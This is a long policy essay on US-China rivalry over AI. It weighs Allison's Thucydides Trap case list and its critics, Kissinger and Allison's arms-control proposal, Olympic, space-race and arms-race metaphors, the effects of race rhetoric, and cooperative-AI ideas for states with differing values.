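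Inspections and frank talks would reduce secrecy, but they can't by themselves make a future superpower keep its promises. Slowing the shift in power can help with that. An agreement to develop frontier models more gradually could reduce the danger of war even if it didn't change which country ended up ahead. Like other limits, it would need verification.

### Values and power in the sixteen cases

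If power alone decided whether rivals fought, similar political systems should not have made peace more likely. The table roughly sorts the rivalries by how similar the two sides' political systems were, a classification the Belfer Center doesn't make. It lists the ruling power first. "Similar" rivals had broadly the same kind of government and no major conflict over religion or ideology. "Partly different" rivals include monarchies with different religions, and groups of powers in which only some differed from the other side.

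| Political systems | War | No war |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | France and the Hapsburgs (16th century); France and Germany (1870) | Portugal and Spain (15th century); Britain and the United States (early 20th century); Britain and France against Germany (since the 1990s) |
| Partly different | Hapsburgs and Ottomans; Hapsburgs and Sweden; Dutch Republic and England; France and Britain against Russia (Crimean War); China and Russia against Japan; Britain, with France and Russia, against Germany (First World War) | None |
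| Opposed | France and Britain (1689–1763); Britain and France (1792–1815); Soviet Union, France and Britain against Germany (Second World War); United States and Japan | United States and Soviet Union |

Two of the five similar pairs went to war, compared with ten of the other eleven, which gives some support to the view that values matter. If values made no difference, at least three of the four peaceful cases would fall among the similar pairs only about 6 percent of the time. But that figure depends on debatable choices about which pairs count as similar. The Hapsburgs, Ottomans and Swedes all had hereditary monarchs, and counting the Hapsburgs' rivalries with the other two as similar raises the figure to 19 percent.

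The peaceful cases also have explanations other than shared values. Spain and Portugal were short of money after earlier wars, and a pope who could excommunicate their monarchs helped divide the New World between them. Germany, France and Britain were already allies when Germany reunified, and American troops protected all three.

Britain and the United States nearly fought in the 1890s over a border dispute in Venezuela, although both had elected governments. Britain then gave way on the Canadian border, fishing rights and control of the future Panama Canal. The Belfer Center attributes this mostly to British weakness, since Britain faced threats closer to home and had no possible ally in the Americas. In 1904 the head of the Royal Navy expected a war with the United States to end in "an overwhelming and humiliating defeat". Lord Salisbury, a former prime minister, regretted that Britain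 hadn't intervened in the American Civil War to reduce the power of the United States.

Still, shared values may have made it easier for Britain to give way to the United States. American naval tonnage nearly tripled between 1900 and 1910, but Britain left the American fleet out of the standard it used to size its own navy, while it raced to outbuild Germany. Distance explains some of this. Kori Schake, a defense scholar who wrote a history of the transition, gives more weight to the two countries' growing sense that they were alike. In the debate around Cato Unbound's *Maintaining America’s Position Is the Real Goal* (2018), Schake doubted that growing richer makes countries democratic and peaceful, and Allison broadly agreed.

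The United States and the Soviet Union are the closest precedent for rivals with opposed systems and nuclear weapons. James Forrestal, the first American secretary of defense, thought Soviet communism was as incompatible with democracy as Nazism was. The two countries took opposite sides in wars in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan, but their own armed forces never openly fought each other. According to the Belfer Center, most historians credit the fear of nuclear destruction for this, while others point to the distance between the two countries, reconnaissance, or the agreements of the 1970s and 1980s. Luck may have mattered too, since President Kennedy thought the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 had a one-in-three chance of ending in nuclear war.

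Shared values seem to make peace easier, but the Cold War shows that rivals can avoid a direct war without them. Nuclear deterrence is the most likely reason the two superpowers survived, so this precedent is less comforting for anyone who fears that AI will weaken deterrence.

### How little sixteen cases can prove

Allison's list is too small to give a precise chance of war between the United States and China. War followed in 75 percent of the cases, but even if they were a random sample, that would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 48 and 93 percent. The cases also aren't independent, since the Second World War supplies two of the twelve wars and Germany appears in four of the rivalries.

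Hanania (2021), in *Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth*, argues that the problem is how Allison chose his cases, not how few there are. Allison never defines how large or fast a "rapid shift" must be. His list includes Germany's growing influence in Europe since the 1990s, but not the United States replacing France in Southeast Asia. Graduate students and faculty at New York University repeated the exercise and found 21 cases, then dropped three they thought were mainly about religion or dynasties.

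The Belfer Center answers the charge of selection bias by saying it tried to include every case, not a sample. That reply works only if the definition of a case is sound, and Hanania thinks it isn't, because Allison counts only powers that already threaten one another. This is like picking out the most aggressive people in a bar, counting their fights, and using the result to predict whether any two strong people will fight. If Hanania is right, a China that grew richer without challenging the American position in East Asia would not have been on the list.

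The Harvard team was considering 14 more cases, only seven of which ended in war. Adding them would lower the rate from 75 to 63 percent. Hanania counts one war in seven cases since 1950. Nuclear weapons are the obvious explanation, but satellites, faster communication and greater wealth may also have helped prevent war. Any of these would make the sixteenth-century cases a poor guide to the present.

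Allison accepts part of this criticism. In an appendix to the book, quoted by Hanania, Allison agrees that the case file is too small to establish laws and says it is meant to explore a phenomenon. Hanania replies that this is inconsistent with Allison's claim in *The Atlantic* that, judging by the historical record, war is "more likely than not". Hanania's objection seems fair, because the cases can help show how rivals stumble into war or avoid it, but they can't establish how likely war is.

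The cases also only partly fit the preventive-war model. The model predicts that the declining power will attack, but in the Belfer Center's summaries the rising power seems to have moved first in about eight of the twelve wars. England declared war on the Dutch in 1652, for example, and Japan attacked Russia in 1904. Some of these rising powers also feared decline. Germany was rising against Britain in 1914, but its generals expected the Russian army to outnumber theirs by three to one within three years, and many wanted to fight before then. Knowing which country is rising therefore tells us little about which will attack, and it is probably more useful to know which government expects its position to worsen.

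Allison's reading of Thucydides is also disputed. A study published by NDU Press (2019) argues that Thucydides's text does not support the claim that a meeting of rising and ruling powers has an "inevitable" result, and that leadership and politics matter in the text too. Allison calls the word "inevitable" an exaggeration in the Carnegie Council's *Can America and China Escape Thucydides Trap*. An article in China-US Focus grants that his interpretation of Thucydides has problems, but denies that they make the rest of the book worthless. That is surely right, since the argument about power would be just as good or bad if Thucydides had never written.

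Some critics worry that the thesis could help cause the war it warns about. *War with China*, a scholarly review, notes how often the book repeats the twelve-in-sixteen figure, and that its cover text describes the two countries as "heading toward a war neither wants". Hanania adds that nearly every prominent analyst who accepted Allison's view recommended more confrontation, although Allison lists accommodation as an option. Allison replied to critics in The Diplomat (2017) that complacency adds to the danger, citing a best-seller from before the First World War that persuaded millions of readers that trade made war irrational. The bargaining model supports both concerns, since leaders can fight because they underestimate a rival's determination or because they are too certain that its future demands will be intolerable.

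### Rivalry partnership

Allison has looked for ways out of the trap since finishing the book. In *Could the United States and China Be Rivalry Partners?* (The National Interest, 2019), he named nine possible ones and found none compelling. He was most actively exploring a "rivalry partnership", in which the two countries compete hard in some areas and cooperate closely in others.

The precedent is the Chanyuan Treaty of 1005 between China's Song dynasty and the Liao, a kingdom on its northern border. The Song emperor concluded that his armies could not defeat the Liao, so he agreed to pay them tribute. In Allison's account, the Liao invested the payments in the Song economy, and the two had 120 years of peace. Allison combines this with Kennedy's speech after the Cuban missile crisis, which called for a world "safe for diversity". Kennedy still thought the Soviet system was evil, but no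 longer thought that trying to destroy it was worth the risk of nuclear war.

The treaty fits the bargaining model well. Payments let the two sides share what a war would have destroyed, and the Song agreed to pay more in 1042 when the Liao made new demands. The end of the peace also fits the model, because the peace lasted as long as neither side thought it could do better by ending it. When a third people, the Jurchen, rose against the Liao, the Song broke the treaty and joined the attack. The Liao fell in 1125, and the Jurchen then took northern China from the Song.

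An American president also couldn't easily pay tribute to Beijing, or a Chinese leader to Washington. The modern equivalent would be trade or access to technology, which both governments increasingly treat as sources of military power. Allison's partnership depends more on shared dangers. The 2019 essay lists five that neither country can protect itself from alone: nuclear war, terrorism with weapons of mass destruction, climate change, pandemics and financial crises. It mentions AI only as one of the technologies in which the two countries compete.

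Dividing issues this way requires the two sides to keep a quarrel in one area from ending cooperation in another. This is difficult when the same technology belongs in both areas. For example, an AI model that helps design vaccines may also help design weapons.

### Kissinger and Allison on AI arms control

By October 2023, Allison had come to see AI as a danger that the two countries must manage together. In the *Foreign Affairs* essay *The Path to AI Arms Control*, he and Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state who had negotiated nuclear limits with the Soviet Union, called for the United States and China to begin talks on limiting the most dangerous uses of AI. They wanted to start with these two countries because only they had the researchers and computing power to train the most advanced models, and because an agreement among all countries would take too long.

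Kissinger and Allison did not think governments could simply apply the methods of nuclear arms control to AI. Governments developed nuclear weapons, but private companies lead in AI. Inspectors would also find software harder to count than missiles, because anyone can copy it. And AI changes too quickly for the superpowers to spend decades working out the rules, as they did with nuclear weapons.

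They proposed that President Biden and President Xi begin with a private conversation about how each saw the risks and what each was doing about them at home. A group of American and Chinese scientists and other experts would then advise the two governments. In the longer term, there could be an international agency for AI, similar to the one for nuclear energy.

The proposal starts with the easiest forms of cooperation, talking and warning, and moves toward limits and joint institutions. This order is sensible because talks can reduce mistakes about the other side's intentions before anyone has solved verification. But talking doesn't remove the commitment problem. If both governments expect AI to give one of them overwhelming power within a few years, each will doubt that the other would keep its promises afterward. The proposal is much more promising if the shift is slow, or if the limits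 cover uses that neither side needs to stay competitive, such as AI control of nuclear weapons.

By 2026 Allison was cautiously hopeful, for reasons that had little to do with AI. In the 2025 tariff fight, when Beijing restricted rare earths, Washington and Beijing had learned how badly each could hurt the other. *Graham Allison Sees ‘Mutual Deterrence’ Stabilizing China-U.S. Relations* (Xu, 2026) reports that in January Allison called this "mutual deterrence" and thought it steadied the relationship. Allison still considered Taiwan the most likely trigger for a war and wanted officials below the two presidents to talk privately and continuously.

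### Xi Jinping's use of the phrase

Xi has adopted Allison's term, but he has changed how he uses it. In Seattle in 2015, he said there was "no such thing" as the trap. In 2023, he told US Senator Chuck Schumer that it was "not inevitable". Harvard Kennedy School reported that at the Beijing summit on May 14, 2026, he asked President Trump whether their countries could overcome it and create a new kind of relationship between great powers. Xi and his senior advisers have also discussed ways out of the trap with Allison in person, according to a Harvard Kennedy School overview.

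The phrase suits Beijing because it attributes the rivalry to the two countries' relative positions rather than to the character of the Chinese state. It also treats them as equals and implies that the ruling power should accommodate the rising one. On the day of the summit, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman wrote that Xi had warned Trump of "clashes and even conflicts" if the two countries mishandled Taiwan. Rising powers started many of the wars on Allison's list, so Americans can accept his warning without accepting that they alone must give way.

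## The Olympic comparison and other images of a race

During the Paris Olympics of August 2024, Allison compared the US-China rivalry to the Olympics, a more peaceful contest than the war between Athens and Sparta. In The National Interest's *China vs. America*, he used the medal table to illustrate the whole relationship. China won its first Olympic medals only in 1984, but in 2008 it won 48 golds to the United States' 36.

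Allison thinks China has caught up similarly outside sport. Before the 2020 presidential election, he and the China scholar Ezra Vogel led a Harvard group that compared the two countries in five contests: economic, technological, military, diplomatic and ideological. The group found that China had caught up or nearly caught up in all five, and had moved ahead in some. It treated ideology as only one of the five contests, whereas people who see the rivalry as a contest of values would say that the other four mostly serve the ideological one.

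### Allison's five lessons

The essay draws five lessons from the Games:

1. **Rivalry improves performance.** Athletes run faster against a strong opponent than alone, and countries that compete and trade can both grow richer.
2. **Only one competitor can win gold.** Even partners who produce something together have to divide it, and a country that dominates an industry such as semiconductors gains power over others.
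3. **China competes in earnest, whatever its diplomats say.** Xi Jinping is a boxer who has praised "endurance, strength, and control in the ring".
4. **The real stakes include survival.** A country that loses at the Olympics loses some pride, but one that falls behind in wealth, technology or military power may lose its security.
5. **The rivals still need each other.** Neither can prevent nuclear war, climate change or a global depression alone. The Olympic movement added the word "together" to its motto in 2021.

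The Chinese diplomats Allison had in mind include Xie Feng, the ambassador to Washington, who said that countries should compete for "excellence in a racing field" instead of "beating one another in a wrestling ring". Training a better AI model is like running faster, while American export controls on chips are like holding an opponent down, as were China's restrictions on rare earths in 2025. The distinction is useful even though it suits Beijing. In the formal race model, a country can increase its lead either way, but holding the rival back seems more likely to make the rival fear defeat.

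Allison gave the United States about an 80 percent chance of finishing first at the Paris Olympics. The United States and China each won 40 golds, but the United States won more medals overall, 126 to 91. The result therefore depended on whether one counted golds or all medals, and comparisons of AI models often depend on the choice of measure in the same way.

The essay mentions AI only as a technology in which American companies lead. It does not list AI among the shared dangers, although Allison and Kissinger had called for talks on AI arms control ten months earlier.

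### What the comparison assumes

Olympic rivalry is safe because the competitors agree on the rules, accept referees, compete in separate events, meet again in four years and go home unharmed if they lose. The US-China rivalry over AI meets these conditions only in part.

The United States and China each have rules for AI at home. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology executive who worked in China for many years, estimated that the Chinese regulator had checked more than 700 models before their release. But these rules don't govern the contest between them, and no referee can disqualify a government that ignores a danger to everyone else. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two "barely controlled AI races", one between companies and one between superpowers, limited only by money and physical resources.

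The idea of separate events fits AI better. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under President Biden, argued in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that the competition is splitting into many fields, including models, computing power, global standards and robots, and that an advantage in one doesn't automatically carry over to the others. By his figures, American companies control about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10 percent. Graylin writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that China accounts for 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots. Kahl expects an "asymmetric" balance in which each country leads in different fields.

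AI's fields are less separate than swimming and wrestling, though. A model that is very good at research could help its owner design better chips, robots and weapons, so a large enough lead in models might spread to the other fields.

So far the contest has also been repeated, like the Olympics, because a company that falls behind can release a better model a few months later. Anyone who believes in a decisive lead expects this to stop at some point. If they are right, the Olympic comparison will then fail, because winning at one Games does not give a champion the power to prevent the next.

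The Olympic comparison fits AI worst in its assumption that competitors can lose safely. A sprinter who takes risks may tear a muscle, but a reckless AI developer could harm people in both countries and elsewhere. This danger also weakens Allison's first lesson, since rivalry can improve a model's abilities while reducing the time its developer spends making it safe.

### The boycotts of 1980 and 1984

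Politics can disrupt even a contest with rules and referees, for reasons unrelated to those rules. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Carter led dozens of countries in boycotting the 1980 Moscow Olympics. Four years later, the Soviet Union and 13 allies stayed away from the Los Angeles Games, saying their athletes would not be safe there.

An agreement on AI could collapse in the same way, for example during a crisis over Taiwan, even if both sides had fully complied with it. It might be more fragile than the Games, because a country that boycotts the Olympics gives up its chance of medals, while one that leaves an agreement to limit AI can build whatever the agreement prohibited.

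The boycotts were temporary, and both superpowers competed in Seoul in 1988. The boycotts didn't end all cooperation either. The invasion of Afghanistan ended any chance that the US Senate would approve SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, but both governments broadly respected its limits until 1986. Leaders may be more willing to give up an agreement when its benefits are mostly symbolic.

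China's choices don't fit a contest of values. China joined the American boycott of the Moscow Games, then defied the Soviet boycott by going to Los Angeles, where it won those first medals. A communist government sided with the United States both times, largely because it feared Soviet power.

### The dispute over Chinese swimmers

In April 2024 the *New York Times* and the German broadcaster ARD reported that 23 Chinese swimmers had tested positive for a banned heart drug in early 2021, months before the Tokyo Olympics. China's anti-doping agency concluded that the swimmers had eaten contaminated food from a hotel kitchen and let them compete. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) decided it could not disprove this explanation and did not appeal. Neither agency told the public about the tests, and some of the swimmers won medals in Tokyo.

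The head of the US Anti-Doping Agency accused both organizations of a cover-up, which they denied. WADA asked a retired Swiss prosecutor to review the case, and he found that WADA had not favored China and that its decision was reasonable. Many Americans were unconvinced, partly because WADA had chosen the reviewer, and the US government withheld its 2024 contribution to the agency, about $3.6 million. Chinese officials accused the Americans of double standards. They cited Erriyon Knighton, an American sprinter who had blamed a positive test on contaminated meat and was cleared by an arbitrator. In 2025 the Court of Arbitration for Sport, the highest court in sport, overturned that decision and banned Knighton for four years.

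Everyone in the swimmers' case accepted the test results but disagreed about what explained them and who had the right to decide. Inspectors of an AI agreement could face the same problem if they found a data center using far more power than its owner had declared. The owner might have an innocent explanation, and the other government would have to trust whoever accepted it.

The case also shows the weakness of letting a country investigate itself and then keeping the result secret. An outside body that accepts the country's explanation in private can look as if it is covering up an offense, even if the explanation is true. AI inspections would be more credible if both governments could see the evidence and appeal to an arbiter that neither had appointed alone. This would be harder than in sport, because the evidence could contain military secrets.

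### The space race and the arms race

American officials compare AI with the space race more often than with the Olympics. As Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, point out, the Trump administration's plan calls for winning in AI "just like we won the space race". Others speak of an arms race. Graylin would rather speak of a "platform race", in which companies compete to have the most people build on their technology. These images suggest quite different things about winning and about rules:

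| Image | Finishing line | Cost of coming second | Shared rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympic event | Set in advance | No gold, but another chance later | Detailed, with referees |
| Space race | A landing on the Moon | Lost prestige | A few, such as a ban on nuclear weapons in orbit |
| Arms race | None | Possible defeat or blackmail | None at first, but rivals may agree on limits |
| Platform race | None | Fewer users and less influence | Often common technical standards |

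The space race had a clear end largely because the United States picked one. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite and the first human into orbit, President Kennedy chose a goal distant enough that Americans could reach it first. AI has no agreed goal of this kind. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual candidate, but experts disagree about how to define it and even whether it already exists.

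Graylin recommends the space race as a model for AI because it benefited the wider economy, citing GPS, Teflon and the forerunner of the internet. These are poor examples because a chemist discovered Teflon in 1938 and the US Defense Department developed the other two. The superpowers' cooperation during the race is a better reason for the comparison. They agreed on rules for space in 1967, two years before the Moon landing.

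An arms race has no natural end. The law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that a country could win one for good only by conquering its rival, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it so severely that it gave in permanently. They think officials who want this kind of victory should say so openly. Talk of an arms race also makes any exchange with the other side look like help for an enemy, which is reasonable for cyberweapons but much less so for software that reads X-rays. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* made a similar point in 2018, comparing AI to the combustion engine and predicting many arms races in AI instead of one. But the image has one advantage for people who want cooperation, because it is well known that arms races can lead to agreed limits.

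### Whether the two countries are in a race

Critics of the word "race" have two main arguments. The first is that the United States and China want different things from AI. Graylin says two countries are racing only if they are trying to reach the same goal. When Washington offered to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China, Beijing held its companies back from buying them, although Graylin thinks the chips were about twice as good as Huawei's. A government desperate to reach AGI first would presumably have taken them. Kyle Chan of Brookings told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy and are not aiming for AGI. Transformer found no mention of AGI in China's main plan for spreading AI through industry.

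This evidence is good but incomplete. Refusing American chips might help China in a longer race by building up its own chip industry. China's latest Five-Year Plan mentions exploring paths to general AI, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build it. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), David Edelman, a former White House official, rejected the idea of a single race but said racing was "more baked into the dynamic in China" than in the United States.

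*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, who argues that the actual race to AGI is mainly among American companies. If he is right, a Chinese slowdown would do little to ease the race, and the US government could do a lot to ease it without China's cooperation.

The other argument is that AI knowledge spreads too fast for anyone to stay ahead. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The company said little about its methods, but the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a similar model four months later. Arbel and Tokson conclude that when the leader speeds up, its rivals may speed up too. They acknowledge that leads in stealth aircraft and in the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades, but those leads depend on factories and skills that are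 hard to copy.

Leaks also depend partly on policy, since American companies can publish less and make it harder for others to train on their models' answers. Arbel and Tokson also doubt that self-improving AI would produce a lasting lead, because returns usually diminish and hardware and electricity would still be scarce. That doubt has become harder to sustain since they wrote in May, as American companies now rely more on AI to build its successors.

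Graylin compares the US-China rivalry over AI to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, while each can catch a hare alone. In Graylin's view, the stag is superintelligence, which the United States is pursuing by itself, and the hares are the gains China is making by putting ordinary AI to work. But the United States may not need China's help to build superintelligence. The comparison works better if the stag is superintelligence that is safe for everyone, because carelessness by either country could make it unsafe for both.

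### Why a short lead could still matter

Some people who dislike the word "race" still think it is worth being ahead. Dean Ball, who worked on the Trump administration's plan, calls "race" an "especially inapt metaphor" in Hyperdimensional's *The Bitter Lessons* and compares the two countries to ships sailing toward an unknown continent. But he thinks arriving first is probably an advantage. Anthropic argues that a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 would be "enormously advantageous" and would also help American efforts to discuss safety with Chinese experts.

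The strongest argument that a short lead matters comes from cybersecurity. The economics blog Noahpinion warns that if the best models can break into any system that a weaker model defends, the balance of power could shift decisively. A country with a lead of a few months could use its model to find and repair weaknesses in its own banks and power grids before a rival's model could exploit them. Chan, who also rejects the idea of a single race, thinks the United States should keep its lead in cybersecurity.

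Short leads matter much less for most other military uses. The Cipher Brief calls a lead of a few months "effectively meaningless" to armed forces, which adopt new technology slowly. Graylin notes that approving a model for secret American military work can take over a year, and cites reports that planners of recent operations against Iran used a 20-month-old model.

A lead can be valuable even if it is far from a final victory. Governments will probably find it hardest to accept limits on AI for cyberattacks, where a lead of a few months can matter. They have less to lose by cooperating where a small lead makes little difference.

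### What race language changes

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, warned that talk of a race, like a race itself, could make conflict more likely and encourage developers to cut corners on safety. They gave arguments for these risks but did not measure them.

The most direct test of public opinion is an experiment reported in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019). The researchers told Americans that an AI arms race was beginning, then gave some of them one of three short articles. An article urging the United States to stay ahead of China had little effect. One that quoted Elon Musk and warned that the race could cause a catastrophic war cut support for more military AI by 27 percent. A third, which gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on common humanity, also had little effect.

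The experiment can't show how the word "race" affects opinion, because all participants, even those given no article, read that an arms race was beginning. But it suggests that calls to beat China don't easily change minds. It also found almost no correlation between support for military AI and support for cooperation with China, so many Americans evidently didn't see the two as alternatives.

Recent polls are consistent with this. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 percent of respondents rated American leadership in AI at least 6 out of 10 in importance. Yet Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found in April 2026 that most voters would choose stricter rules even if China might take the lead. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that support for oversight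 held up across different question wordings, though the institute campaigns for such oversight.

Race language seems to matter more among officials and lobbyists. Transformer reported that opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that such talk has weakened regulation at home and reduced international initiatives to "toothless statements of principle". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, quoted by Arbel and Tokson, said that adopting military AI too slowly was more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", where alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend.

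It is hard to tell how often the language of a race causes a policy and how often it only helps win support for one. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said the success of DeepSeek's model showed that Trump had been right to cancel Biden's AI order. But Trump had promised during the 2024 campaign to cancel it, months before DeepSeek released the model. The same language has also supported opposite policies. The Biden administration restricted chip sales in order to beat China, and Sacks wanted Chinese AI to run on American chips for the same stated reason.

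The effect on China may be more important, but there is less evidence of it. Transformer reported that when the White House published its plan in July 2025, a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai said the plan's opening line about a race for "global dominance" made life very hard for Chinese advocates of safety guardrails. A paper on the website of Tsinghua CISS, a security research center in Beijing, calls the race narrative misleading and potentially harmful.

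In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see no clear sign that China is racing to superintelligence, but they warn that it may feel compelled to start if the idea of a race takes hold. Ball is much more confident about the American strategy but shares this worry. He thinks prominent Americans should stop talking about using AGI to create a permanent American-led order, because such talk could persuade Beijing to make AGI its goal too.

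## How states and AI systems with different values can cooperate

The United States and China compete for influence and military strength, but their rivalry over AI is seldom zero-sum. Both would lose, for example, if an AI accident started a war. Game theorists call this a mixed-motive situation, because the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Such parties may have good reasons to cooperate even if they despise each other's values.

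### Cooperative AI

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed a field of research on how AI can help people, organizations and machines cooperate. The field covers AI agents that have to cooperate with each other, such as self-driving cars on the same road, and tools that help people cooperate, such as translation software. It takes each party's goals as given and looks for ways to make everyone better off, unlike research on alignment. This approach suits the US and China because neither government is likely to change the other's values.

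Dafoe and colleagues think pure conflict is rare. In the simplest kind of game, two players each have two options and rank the four possible outcomes. There are 144 such games, and in the overwhelming majority the players share some interests. With three or more players, pure conflict almost disappears, because two of them can usually gain by working together against another.

Pure conflict is rare in the list of games, but that doesn't show how often governments face it, because their disputes aren't a random sample from the list. Someone who believes in a decisive lead could argue that the United States and China are playing one of the exceptions. But a difference in values doesn't by itself create pure conflict, in which every gain for one side is a loss for the other.

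In 2021 Dafoe and five co-authors published a commentary in *Nature*, *Cooperative AI*, which describes self-driving cars as novices at coordinating with pedestrians and other cars. According to the University of Waterloo, where one of the six works, they called for more research on cooperative games, on norms, and on social tools that promote cooperation.

The 2020 paper divides the ability to cooperate into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. The September 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in Washington provides an example of each.

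Understanding means knowing what the other side wants, believes and can do. After the summit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and Beijing an "AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Trump dislikes the term "AI" and uses "super intelligence" for all of it. A Chinese official who didn't know this could have concluded that Washington wanted to discuss only superintelligence in the usual sense.

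The US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Suppose an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers. A quick US message that this was an accident might prevent retaliation, but China would have reason to doubt it, because a government that had ordered the attack would send the same message. The channel will therefore work better if the sender can include evidence, such as the agent's instructions.

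Commitment means making a promise that others can rely on. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of a driver who will make room for another car only if that car promises to keep moving across the lanes. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that at the summit the two sides said they would keep working on a pledge to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of each other's goods, and agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications. Tariff cuts are fairly easy to trust because each government can see the other's tariffs and can restore its own, but a promise about a secret AI model has neither advantage.

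Institutions are the rules and bodies that keep cooperation going after a particular deal. A US-China Board of Trade began work the week of the summit. The AI dialogue is much weaker because officials can only exchange views there, but regular meetings give them a reason to keep talking when relations are bad.

### Different values and opposed interests

Two governments can sometimes reach a deal more easily because they care about different things. Suppose Washington and Beijing negotiate over two issues, and each divides 100 points between them according to how much they matter to it. Washington gives 80 points to the first issue and 20 to the second, and Beijing does the opposite. If they split both issues equally, each gets 50 points (half of 80 plus half of 20). If each gets its way completely on the issue it values more, each gets 80.

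Now suppose both put 80 points on the first issue. Whatever one side gains, the other loses, so no trade can give both more than the 50 points they get from an equal split. Similar values can therefore make a conflict worse. France and the Hapsburgs, one of the rivalries on Allison's list, were both Catholic monarchies, and they fought for decades over the same parts of Italy.

Both sides can gain from a trade even if they care most about the same issue. Suppose each divides 100 points between two issues according to how much it values them, and Washington puts 80 on the first while Beijing puts 60. Washington could take three-quarters of the first issue, and Beijing could take the rest of it and all of the second. Washington would then get 60 points and Beijing 55, compared with 50 each from an equal split.

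But each side has a reason to hide its priorities. In the original example, Washington could pretend to care equally about both issues. Winning the first would then seem to be worth only 50 points to it, and Beijing might concede a quarter of the second to get a deal. Washington's real score would rise from 80 to 85, and Beijing's would fall from 80 to 60. If both sides bluffed like this, they might miss the trade.

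The example also covers only things that the two sides have to divide. If both put 80 points on preventing a pandemic, success gives 80 points to each. AI raises questions of all these kinds, and this table sorts some of them roughly:

| Question | What the two sides want | Room for both to gain |
|---|---|---|
| What chatbots say at home | Each wants its own rules in its own country | Large, if neither tries to change the other's rules |
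| Warnings about AI accidents | Both want to avoid retaliation by mistake | Large |
| Chips and rare earths | China wants chips, and the United States wants rare earths | Some, but chips also make China stronger |
| Technical standards in other countries | Each wants its own to spread | Small, unless common standards help both to sell |
| A decisive lead | Each wants it, or at least wants to deny it to the other | Almost none, except by agreeing that nobody gets it |

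A government's values affect how much it cares about each issue. If Washington cares most about free speech in America and Beijing about party rule in China, both can have what they want. But if Washington wants to end party rule in China, or Beijing wants to silence its critics abroad, their goals conflict. The belief that a lead in AI would be decisive has a similar effect, because it makes that lead seem more important than everything else the two governments could trade.

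The argument against cooperation based on conflicting values is strongest if each state wants to change the other's society, or can't be safe unless it does. Large differences between the two societies are not enough to support that argument.

### Agreeing on what to do, but not why

Two governments can agree on a practice for different reasons. *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020), written by researchers in Britain and China, applies this idea to Europe and North America on one side and East Asia on the other. The paper argues that misunderstandings undermine trust between these regions more than people usually suppose, and fundamental disagreements less. It also argues that where the disagreements are real, countries don't need common standards for every use of AI and can sometimes settle a practical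 question without agreeing on the principles behind it.

CSER, a Cambridge research center, adds in a summary of the paper that talk of an AI race often goes with a belief in "irresolvable differences" of values, and that this threatens cooperation. Gabbott wrote in *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance* that the paper had received surprisingly little attention outside universities in the roughly two and a half years since its publication.

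The 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a precedent for agreement between states with different values. The French philosopher Jacques Maritain, who took part in UNESCO's preparatory discussions, reported that people with violently opposed ideologies could agree on a list of rights as long as nobody asked them why. The precedent is only partly encouraging, because the Soviet Union and its allies abstained from the vote, and governments have interpreted the same rights very differently since.

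States may find it easier to agree on tests of AI models than on rights. An American official and a Chinese official might both want models to refuse to help make a pathogen, the American because people have a right to life and the Chinese official because an outbreak would threaten social stability. They could still use the same test, in which biologists ask a model for dangerous instructions and grade its answers, because the result wouldn't depend on which official was right about politics.

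Such an agreement is weakest when something unforeseen happens. A shared reason for a rule lets people work out how it applies to a new case. Without one, they have to negotiate again. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) similarly predicts that AI agents negotiating on behalf of people will often fail to cooperate if they lack a shared understanding of values and norms. It proposes that the agents make commitments based on their values, which would guide them in many unforeseen situations.

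But the paper leaves open how to stop agents from falsely claiming to have principles. Between governments that distrust each other, this problem is probably worse than having to renegotiate, so a narrow rule that both can check seems safer than a broad principle that each suspects the other of only pretending to hold.

### Shared words with opposed meanings

A more damaging objection is that the two sides may not have agreed even on the practice. Since the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, two governments could sign a promise to make AI "safe" and then help each other with quite different things. In the September statements, the governments instead used different words for the same dialogue, which is much less dangerous because everyone can see the difference.

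The United States and China could disagree about what counts as an "incident" in the new channel. If a chatbot persuaded thousands of Chinese users to join a protest, Beijing might call that an incident, while Washington would call it free speech. Officials from both countries could find such disagreements in advance by writing a few dozen hypothetical cases and separately marking which ones they would report. They could then limit the channel to the cases both sides had marked, such as an AI agent breaking into a power company's network.

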